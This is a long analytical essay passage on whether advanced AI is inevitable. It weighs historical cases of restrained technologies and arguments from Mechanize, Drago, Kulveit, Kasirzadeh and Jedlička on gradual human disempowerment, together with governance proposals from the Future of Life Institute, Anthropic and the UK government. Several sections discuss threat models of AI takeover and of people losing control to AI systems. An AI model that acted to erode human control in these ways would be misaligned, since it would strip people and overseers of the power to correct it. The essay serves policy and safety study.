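In a separate comment, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and said that many needed much more analysis. Some will probably be ruled out. *Paths Untaken* includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, but Enomoto found that Japanese villagers kept thousands of guns. It also attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, though the poor range of early batteries is at least as good an explanation. But Maas may also have missed many cases, because weapons that nobody built are rarely documented in detail. He found that people usually stopped because of cost, infighting or a belief that the technology would not work. Worry about the risks, or about treaties and public opinion, was decisive in only a few cases.

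In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace thinks that economic pressure is generally weaker than people suppose. She lists valuable research that safety or ethical rules have slowed, including work on strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939.

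Her colleagues have tried to estimate the value of a few cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last updated in 2023, estimates that deliberately cooling the climate would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It puts the value of infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines in the same range, plus 100,000 to a million lives. It values the nuclear power that some countries turned down at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

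These sums are large, but most of the money would not have gone to whoever made the decision. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with every other country, and a hospital ethics board gains nothing when a vaccine arrives early. Mechanize's second premise is about technologies that give one country or company an advantage over its rivals, so testing it requires cases where a country that gave up a technology risked losing out to one that didn't.

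### Five cases

**Nuclear weapons.** According to Maas, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The countries that abstained gave up the most effective deterrent against invasion, although many had a partial substitute in a US promise to defend them. Governments therefore prevented most of the spread they had feared, but only after the bomb had been invented. Barnett and colleagues emphasise the countries that went ahead and kept their stockpiles, and North Korea, which is poor and isolated, shows how hard it is to stop a determined country.

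Which part of that record matters for AI depends on the kind of danger AI poses. Holding the number of countries with a dangerous system to nine is an achievement if the risk grows with that number, but it would not help if MIRI is right that the first superintelligence would kill everyone.

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and most countries have since joined a 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. The United States gave up less than it might seem, because germs work slowly and can infect the army that releases them, and because it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme for nearly two decades. The ban therefore reduced the number of countries with biological weapons but did not eliminate the weapons.

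**Human cloning.** In 1996, scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and there is no confirmed case of it. For most people who want a child, fertility treatment is a good substitute. Grace includes cloning among a group of reproductive technologies that could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued them, even without an agreement among themselves. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

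Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning appears to be a real counterexample, but say it is too early to tell. Cloned children would take decades to grow up and give their country any advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This delay does weaken the incentive to clone people, but it also means the case can't yet support either side's view of the long run.

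**Supersonic airliners.** In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner after a campaign about its noise, cost and possible damage to the atmosphere. Two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flights over American land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and roughly halved Atlantic crossing times, but ordinary jets were a close substitute and far cheaper to run. Concorde lost its makers a great deal of money, so the Americans gave up speed and prestige but probably no profit. The refusal may also prove temporary, because President Trump ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the ban.

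**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Production has almost ended. CFCs were useful and profitable, and at the time of the agreement the industry had ready substitutes for only some of their uses. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop the rest. The agreement also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join.

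Some manufacturers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and they later traced the increase largely to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Unlike the germ-weapons treaty, the CFC agreement covered something outsiders could detect from a distance.

None of the five cases involved stopping a technology that promised its adopters a quick, overwhelming advantage and had no substitute. Nuclear weapons come closest, and they were only partly restrained. The record is therefore compatible with Mechanize's second premise but does not establish it, because so few technologies have met that description, and most of those that might have were weapons.

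### Would full automation be decisive?

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their third premise with cleaning. A vacuum helps a cleaner work faster, but somebody still has to be in the room. A company with a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. They apply this reasoning to nearly every job and expect any nation that does not adopt AI to fall far behind.

The last few human tasks could limit how much automation speeds up production. Suppose people still have to do 5 percent of the work on every product and machines do the rest instantly. Each product then takes at least 5 percent of the original time, so production can become at most 20 times faster (1 / 0.05). If people do 1 percent of the work, the limit is 100 times. A country that required a human at every stage could therefore fall far behind one that didn't, as Barnett and colleagues predict.

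The result is different if the 5 percent consists of whole occupations that other industries don't have to wait for. A country could reserve teaching small children or judging criminal trials for people, and its factories and laboratories would hardly slow down. Competition might force countries to automate most of their economies and still leave them free to decide about the rest. So even if the other two premises are true, "full" automation does not follow.

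Grace makes the more basic objection that nobody is under economic pressure to build a machine that harms its owner. If a superintelligence would probably kill its makers, it is worth less than nothing to them, and they would build it only by mistake. She allows that they might be committed to the mistake, or might accept a distant danger for a chance at scientific success. Even so, whether advanced AI is a decisive advantage depends on whether anyone can control it, and Barnett and colleagues do not show in their essay about incentives that anyone can.

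Mechanize also calls full automation desirable, because it could bring abundance and new medicines. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below the level needed to stay alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government support or charity instead. Drago doubts that those with the wealth would keep sharing it. Barnett's estimate also bears on whether automation is inevitable, because voters who believed the estimate would have a strong reason to resist automation.

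### Choosing what to develop first

Drago argues for differential technological development, not for stopping AI. Differential development means speeding up protective or less harmful technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Technologies have prerequisites, but at any moment people can choose among several next steps. Programmers, for instance, can develop new ways of defending a network before new ways of attacking it.

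His main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors then funded solar and wind power before either could compete, and solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Now renewables often compete with fossil fuels on price. This is a good answer to Mechanize's point about nuclear power. A lack of substitutes may make a technology hard to refuse, but people can create substitutes on purpose, as chemical companies did for CFCs.

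The example also shows the limits of the method. The change has taken decades, and the world still burns huge amounts of coal, oil and gas. Renewables spread fastest once they were cheap, so incentives eventually caused much of the change.

Drago's other examples mostly show people speeding technology up. The American government got astronauts to the Moon long before any business would have. Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donated money. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. If he is right, the timing of AI was never fixed. But one organisation can speed up a technology alone, while slowing it down usually takes the cooperation of everyone who could build it.

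He wants engineers to work on AI systems that help people do a task instead of replacing them. These would include models trained to serve one person, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and very capable systems for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He expects these systems to improve quickly because individuals who want to keep their jobs outnumber companies that want to automate those jobs.

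This could work for a while, but AI that replaces people also gets cheaper with use. Agents were unreliable when Drago wrote, and he cited that as a reason to expect assistants to be more useful for now. Less than a year later, in August 2026, agents turned the existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checked one with very little help. Drago does not promise success, and he warns that time is short because people who have lost their jobs can't buy many assistants.

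*Water Above the Ocean* is a more sympathetic reply to Mechanize, by a blogger who accepts the label "technodeterminist". The blogger believes that what a society produces does much to determine what it is like. Growing rice, for example, requires many families to share and manage irrigation, while a single family can grow wheat. Ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, so women have tended to do more of the valuable work in societies that farm with hoes. The blogger worries about AI for a similar reason, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may treat them badly.

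Mechanize's stream analogy is open to dispute, because much of the world's water is in clouds, mountain lakes and glaciers rather than at the bottom of a valley, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live largely without modern technology, although they live inside a powerful country that defends them and might not have lasted long beside a hostile neighbour.

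The blogger's better example is the British Empire, which was going to break up sooner or later. Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, but India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if the empire's end was inevitable, the way it ended mattered enormously to the people who lived through it. The blogger largely grants that P(built) is high and argues that P(catastrophe if built) depends on how people go about building advanced AI.

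Mechanize is therefore responsible for the speed it adds. Going faster leaves less time to pass laws and prepare, and the blogger says honest people should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity". The blogger also accepts that delay has victims, such as the people who will die in road accidents that self-driving cars could have prevented. Barnett and colleagues could accept all this and say the benefits of hurrying are worth the risk. But then they would have to defend hurrying as a choice, and they write much less about that in their essay than about inevitability.

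Their belief may also be partly self-fulfilling. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that even if technology does not drive history, "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences." An engineer who thinks full automation will happen anyway has one less reason to refuse to work on it.

### Which cases resemble AI

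The five cases differ from one another in ways that affect how far they apply to AI.

| Technology | Substitute | Gain for a country that defects | Can others detect it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partial, through alliances | Very large | Usually | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Doubtful | With difficulty | Banned, with serious cheating |
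| Human cloning | Fertility treatment | Small and slow | With difficulty | No confirmed case |
| Supersonic airliners | Ordinary jets | Small or negative | Easily | Abandoned after limited use |
| CFCs | Developed partly because of the ban | Small, given trade limits | Yes, in the air | Almost ended |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | Possibly very large | At present, for the largest projects | Undecided |

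Maas doubts that AI is a promising candidate for restraint. Countries and companies have found it easier to drop a technology when it needed many years of work before it earned money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI. Companies can sell each improved model, and several are competing in more than one country. Governments have also found it easier to ban weapons with features that AI mostly lacks.

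Public dislike is the feature that could change fastest. AI Impacts traces how local protests against nuclear power stations grew into national movements. Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear power because its benefits come sooner. A company can train and release a model within a year and might break even a few years later. The commenter thought accidents could still turn the public against AI, depending on what happened and how serious it was.

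That would help only if the accidents came early and were small enough to learn from. Italy and Germany could also replace nuclear electricity with coal, gas or imports. Drago and Mechanize disagree mainly about whether AI has a comparable substitute. If narrow systems and assistants can deliver most of the benefits, a country that gives up more dangerous kinds of AI may lose little. If they can't, AI is more like nuclear weapons, which most countries have done without but the strongest have kept.

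AI development is currently easier to detect than work on germs, which a laboratory can grow in an ordinary building. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would know where to look. Detection gets harder as training gets cheaper, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to become harsher. Barnett and colleagues would say that the technology then gets built anyway, though people could have used the delay to learn how to control it.

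## Gradual disempowerment: catastrophe without a hostile AI

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Gradual disempowerment is their term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. They count it as an existential risk because the loss could be permanent and people might no longer be able to secure the large amounts of land, food and energy they need.

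### How people could lose influence

Institutions serve people partly because people can punish them, by voting out a government or buying from another shop. Institutions also need people. A country whose wealth comes from its workers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its rulers care nothing for them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would remove that need and then weaken people's power to punish institutions.

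David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, went through the steps, starting with jobs, in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. He agrees in principle with economists' common answer to fears of mass unemployment, that there is always more useful work to do and so people should be employable at some wage. But he thinks people would become more trouble than they were worth, like 12-year-olds, whom employers don't want to hire even for a dollar an hour. Once machines were better surgeons, a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless. Investors would then see little point in paying to educate people.

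Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve economic growth. A government that got its wealth and its army from machines would not need to share power. Its unemployed citizens, living on public payments, would have strong reason to become "full-time activists" for larger payments. He expects this to make politics so unstable that governments that excluded their citizens from power would have an advantage over those that didn't.

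A less familiar argument, which Duvenaud credits mainly to Kulveit, concerns culture. Customs that badly harmed their followers used to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex. If AI systems wrote most of the stories, arguments and advice, and increasingly exchanged ideas with one another, an idea could spread widely without doing people any good.

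Each loss makes the others more likely. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns. A government that doesn't need them can use AI to influence what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. A public that comes to see human judgement as slow and unreliable will object less when a ministry replaces more of its staff with AI.

Duvenaud doubts that people would be protected by owning the machines and living on the profits. He compares such owners to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but missed out on most of the new wealth. He also complained that ordinary people could not buy shares in companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic has since gone public, in November 2026, but the Associated Press reported that it was worth well over a trillion dollars by then, so earlier investors had already made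 most of the gains. Duvenaud calls the ownership question one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and accepts that people might keep a small share of income forever. He fears that when land or energy runs short, the rest of the economy will press a few families to justify having so much of it.

### A collapse from smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a more violent route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls the familiar scenario, an abrupt catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, "decisive." In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller harms erode society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

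Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Constant surveillance makes people afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

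No AI system in this story is trying to take over. Somebody presumably launched the cyberattack, but a government or criminal gang could do that with software that follows instructions. Kulveit's version doesn't need an attack, and the economy could grow throughout. Duvenaud expects that life might be comfortable for a long time.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But connections also help vaccines and aid reach people, and the pandemic did not cause a collapse. To show that a collapse would be permanent, she would also have to explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

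### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences examined both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He credits them with bringing the economy, politics and culture into a debate that had mostly been about machines. But he thinks they use the social sciences superficially and so remain largely determinist.

Jedlička's main complaint is that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh use only positive feedback, which amplifies a change, so each harm leads to more harm. He says they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. He connects this with their reliance on systems theory, which treats society as a set of interacting parts and which critics have long faulted for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act. As a result, he says, people in these scenarios are little more than onlookers.

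He wants scenarios to include several social mechanisms, starting with interpretation. People respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it whether or not AI was the cause.

Such beliefs matter more once people organise around them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI industry for their living, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly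 skilled. He sees early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes in San Francisco and London and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data.

Jedlička also emphasises that early decisions can be hard to reverse. In 1846, Parliament settled a dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Decisions about what data to train AI on, or whether to release models openly, could have equally lasting effects. Countries will also make different decisions. He expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb job losses better than the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what the public hears about it. He therefore doubts that people in every country would gradually lose power in the same way.

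His last group of mechanisms is psychological. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and the robots comforted them when their mothers were away. The same robot carer could lead one person to defend AI and another to oppose it, because people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back.

These mechanisms lead to the idea in Jedlička's title. The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, usually the point at which machines begin to improve themselves extremely fast. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that happens because people expect that threshold to arrive, so it could come first. The response has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest would not qualify. People might even prevent the technological singularity,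 and the prediction would then have defeated itself. Or the authorities might crush the revolt and fix the country's course for decades.

The concept is useful because it separates two events that most forecasts combine. It is less useful for forecasting, since Jedlička does not specify how strong a response must be and admits that its timing and character are hard to predict. The 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training would presumably not count, because no leading lab paused. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that an AI takeover remains possible, and that societies may not correct this mistake even though they have usually corrected others.

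### Determinist or incomplete?

Jedlička's charge depends partly on what he means by determinism. He uses the word for both a theory about technology and a way of constructing scenarios that gives most weight to technical momentum. In the second sense, almost any scenario that begins with AI improving and traces the consequences is somewhat determinist.

The charge of determinism is weaker when applied to the paper's theory. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI will strongly shape society, but in their account employers, investors and governments drive most of the change, often because they are competing with one another. Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to slow or avert the process, which would make little sense if they thought technology followed its own course. A scenario that leaves out resistance is incomplete, but it doesn't imply that resistance is useless.

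The omission matters more when someone attaches a probability to the outcome. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. Because that estimate has to account for everything people might do to prevent doom, defending it requires an argument that their efforts will probably fail.

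Jedlička also overstates how much the two accounts leave out. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She allows for temporary recoveries and mentions negative feedback that could fail once a crisis passes a threshold. Her story of 2040 includes riots and wars, but no effective resistance. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI would reduce people's ability to resist, and Jedlička acknowledges that they briefly discuss a revolution, which they expect an AI-equipped security force to prevent.

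A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what negative feedback would have to achieve. Suppose people start with 100 units of influence and lose 10 when AI takes over some of their work. If each loss then causes another one *k* times as large, the total loss is:

10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + … = 10 / (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is less than 1

If *k* is 0.8, people lose 50 units and the process stops, even though all the feedback was positive. If *k* is 1 or more, they eventually lose everything. Resistance lowers *k* by winning back part of each loss. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 would cut the total loss from 50 units to 20, but lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 would only delay the loss of everything. Jedlička is right that a forecast needs to include resistance, but nobody has measured *k* for a real society, so we don't know whether including it would change the result a great deal or hardly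 at all.

It may also change over time. If people lose their ability to resist along with their jobs, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, resistance will be most effective early on. Some of Jedlička's mechanisms would also raise *k*. Bonds with AI companions and an industry full of loyal employees would make AI harder to restrict, and a violent struggle between loyalists and radicals could be the shock that sets off the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

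### Could people respond in time?

Duvenaud had answered part of this objection before Jedlička raised it. When people tell him they would never let things go so far, he replies that competition would force them to, even if everyone wanted to keep humans in charge. He considers honest AI advice the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn people what was coming. But he says people can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as with the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that could help them organise an effective protest.

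He describes the problem as a race. People have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating globally. AI could make coordination much easier while their influence shrinks, so the outcome depends on whether they reach a global agreement while they still have enough power to affect its terms. He says it is not clear whether they will.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, is more optimistic about responding in time. People would have years to understand a slow problem and powerful AI to help them solve it. The blogger also doubts that everyone would lose influence. If AI systems did as their owners wished, the owners would collect the profits, and a few dozen political leaders and company heads would have the motive and the means to protect themselves. The blogger guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is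 about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

That alternative might feel much the same to most people. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes Hadshar's view that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could all continue to exist but stop having much effect. A small elite would benefit, but most people would still lose their say.

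A commenter on the notes, apparently Kulveit, replied that the people formally in charge might not keep real power either. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much people pay or where the money goes. AI systems that served a government as an institution could similarly leave its ministers approving decisions they had not made. The commenter also pointed out that people's investments are safe only while the state enforces their property rights, so keeping control of the state would matter a great deal.

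Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. The English beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, the American colonies rebelled, and the French beheaded Louis XVI, after which British kings were more willing to give way. This history suggests that Jedlička is right to expect a fight, but the kings lost theirs despite having armies and great wealth.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats the loss of resistance as part of the mechanism. In this account, outrage over selected issues makes public deliberation look inefficient, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. People then get out of practice at making such decisions, until they can no longer challenge the ones AI makes. Unlike the earlier accounts, this explains how people might lose the ability to object without anyone suppressing them. But every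 step makes the next one worse, and the last is irreversible, so Jedlička's complaint about positive feedback applies even more strongly here. People who notice that they are losing a skill can practise it, as airline pilots do by flying manually.

### Evidence so far

American workers receive a smaller share of the country's income than in 2000. This is roughly what the first step of Kulveit's argument predicts, but it is weak evidence of disempowerment. Much of the fall came in the 2000s, long before companies used chatbots, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms. Workers can also become richer while their share falls. If a country's income rises from 100 to 110 and pay rises from 50 to 54, workers have 8 percent more money, but their share drops from 50 percent to about 49 percent. The fall also hasn't taken away any American's vote. To support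 Kulveit's argument, researchers would have to show that AI was making the share fall further, and that governments then paid less attention to workers.

There is also evidence of resistance. In a February 2026 YouGov poll that Jedlička cites, most Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. Some Americans have campaigned against new data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Jedlička does not think current protests are large enough to halt the spread of AI, though he thinks they may grow. Many opponents of nearby data centres object to the noise, the water use or the effect on electricity bills, and a company that one county turns away can often build in another.

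Neighbours who oppose a data centre can slow human disempowerment even if they object for other reasons, because AI can't run in a data centre that was never built. Their opposition therefore counts in favour of Jedlička's view that people will push back. It is only weak evidence against Kulveit's view, because he and his colleagues would expect people to be able to block data centres in 2026, while most of them still have jobs.

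The same is true of strikes. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike that lasted almost five months. The strike worked because the studios needed scripts and could not get them elsewhere. A studio that could get good scripts from an AI system would have had much less reason to negotiate. In places where AI has already taken over most of the work, the people who used to do it will find it harder to block a data centre or win a share of the profits.

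## Whether emphasising human governance escapes the charge

People who reject technological determinism often insist that humans govern AI, but they can mean different things. Some want governments to decide whether anyone may build the most advanced AI. Others assume it will be built and want to steer it, while others regard AI as a tool and want people to keep control of it. Only the first position plainly contradicts the autonomy claim.

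### Banning, steering and keeping control

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* similarly argues that Britain should prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them.

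Anthropic describes its work as steering. In its constitution for Claude, it calls building AI a calculated bet and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended this strategy in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes to raise industry standards by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He thinks Anthropic has far more influence if its models are among the best.

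Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, gave a government's version of this in June 2026. In the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, he asked "whether we shape this change… Or allow it to shape us". He offered Britain three options: ignore AI and hope for the best, remove every guardrail, or back British technology companies while remembering who progress should serve. He did not mention trying to stop anyone from building AI.

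On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and step in when it goes wrong. Second, developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

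| Question | Ban superintelligence | Steer from the frontier | Keep humans in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people choose whether anyone builds it? | Yes | Perhaps when and how, but hardly whether | Left open |
| Who would act, and with what power? | Governments, with no enforcer named | AI companies, through example and lobbying | G20 governments, through an agreement they have yet to write |
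| What about rivals? | The ban has to be global | Rivals are the reason to build | The United States and China would both have to agree |
| Can governance fail? | Control can fail; no plan for a broken ban | Yes, which is why careful companies should lead | Yes, because AI could improve faster than control does |

Burnham left open whether people should build the most advanced AI, but his principle comes close to answering the question. On the day he spoke, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a warning from its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially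 more capable systems. If humans must *always* keep control, and nobody has good evidence that they could control such systems, nobody should build them yet. Burnham did not draw this conclusion, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's position.

Britain also has little power to enforce a ban or a guardrail on American companies. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered his institute's help with testing. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The American government has jurisdiction over these companies, but its testing institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

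Companies have the most direct power, because they decide what to train and release. Amodei lists several decisions that he says put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, while selected partners used them to improve their cyber defences. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic steered the technology through these decisions, and another company with the same models might have decided differently.

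### "It is coming, so we must steer it"

Someone who emphasises human governance of AI rejects fatalism but can still accept the autonomy claim. In the formula for risk, governance would then change P(catastrophe if built) but leave P(built) fixed. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) includes steering in his description of determinism. His determinist thinks that some technologies can't be withdrawn once they exist, so the best anyone can do is harness them.

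Governments have often said both that AI is inevitable and that it needs governing. *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who compared AI policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and treated its uncertain future as a reason for leadership and new policies.

The Technology and Society essay on Bernie Sanders extends the complaint to "guardrails". A guardrail keeps a vehicle on the road, but somebody else designed the vehicle and chose where the road goes. The essayist wants people to design AI's "motor" as well. He quotes Langdon Winner, who wrote about 25 years ago that almost everyone outside the academic field believes people must "scramble to catch up with developments" that are beyond deliberation.

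The dispute is partly about the metaphor of a guardrail. Most people would call a law a guardrail if it forbade a company to train a model until outsiders had approved its safety plan, yet such a law could stop the company from building the model. The important question is whether anyone can refuse permission. Burnham's four guardrails let experts check a developer's work, but they don't specify what happens if the developer fails the check.

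"It is coming" can also be true for any one company, because its rivals would carry on without it. The claim can still be false for the companies as a group, because they could agree to stop or a government could make them.

Amodei does not fully accept the autonomy claim. In June 2026 he argued that governments should have the power to block the release of a model, and in September he asked the industry to slow down. But a company that tries to steer AI development from the frontier has to keep its place there. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier while Amodei, its chief executive, was calling for a slower pace.

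Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing. He also objects that its new safety policy drops the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, blames competition across the industry, which he says pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If so, each company that tries to stay in front gives the others a reason to hurry, and the belief that AI is coming helps bring it about.

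A government can make the same mistake about a rival. The Technology and Society essay recalls the letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. It warned that scientists might soon be able to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists hoped to beat Germany to the bomb. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and Einstein deeply regretted signing. He and Szilard had good reason to fear Hitler and wanted the government to deal with a dangerous technology, but they helped to create the weapon they feared.

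### Who "humanity" is

Voluntarism, the opposite error to determinism, is the assumption that people can steer technology simply by deciding to. It is easiest to make when the subject of the sentence is "humanity" or "we". In the gloomy post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes: "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." The labs are companies whose directors could give the order. But "we" might mean Congress, American voters or the readers of a blog, and these groups have very different powers.

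Humanity can't sign a treaty or shut down a data centre. Leo Marx complained that people use the word "technology" to describe a change without saying who made it. People can use "humanity" just as easily to describe a decision without saying who would have to make it, who would lose by it or who would enforce it.

Burnham's principle has this weakness, because a dictator who gave an AI system all its orders would be a human in control of it. Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which is a much better answer. But he wants to reach his agreement through the G20, whose members include China and Saudi Arabia. Talk of a shared future can also hide countries too poor to take part in the arms race. Eisikovits mentions that the great powers might use AI weapons there.

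Dafoe discussed the opposite worry, that people will think they have too little power, in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Rob Wiblin asked whether social constructivists had been morally outraged by people who adopted harmful technologies and then claimed to have had no choice. Dafoe said many schools of thought had made this argument, most recently about AI. Critics of what they call the AGI ideology object to talk of AGI as inevitable and certain to have particular properties. In Dafoe's summary, such talk "deprives citizens of agency to reimagine what it could be".

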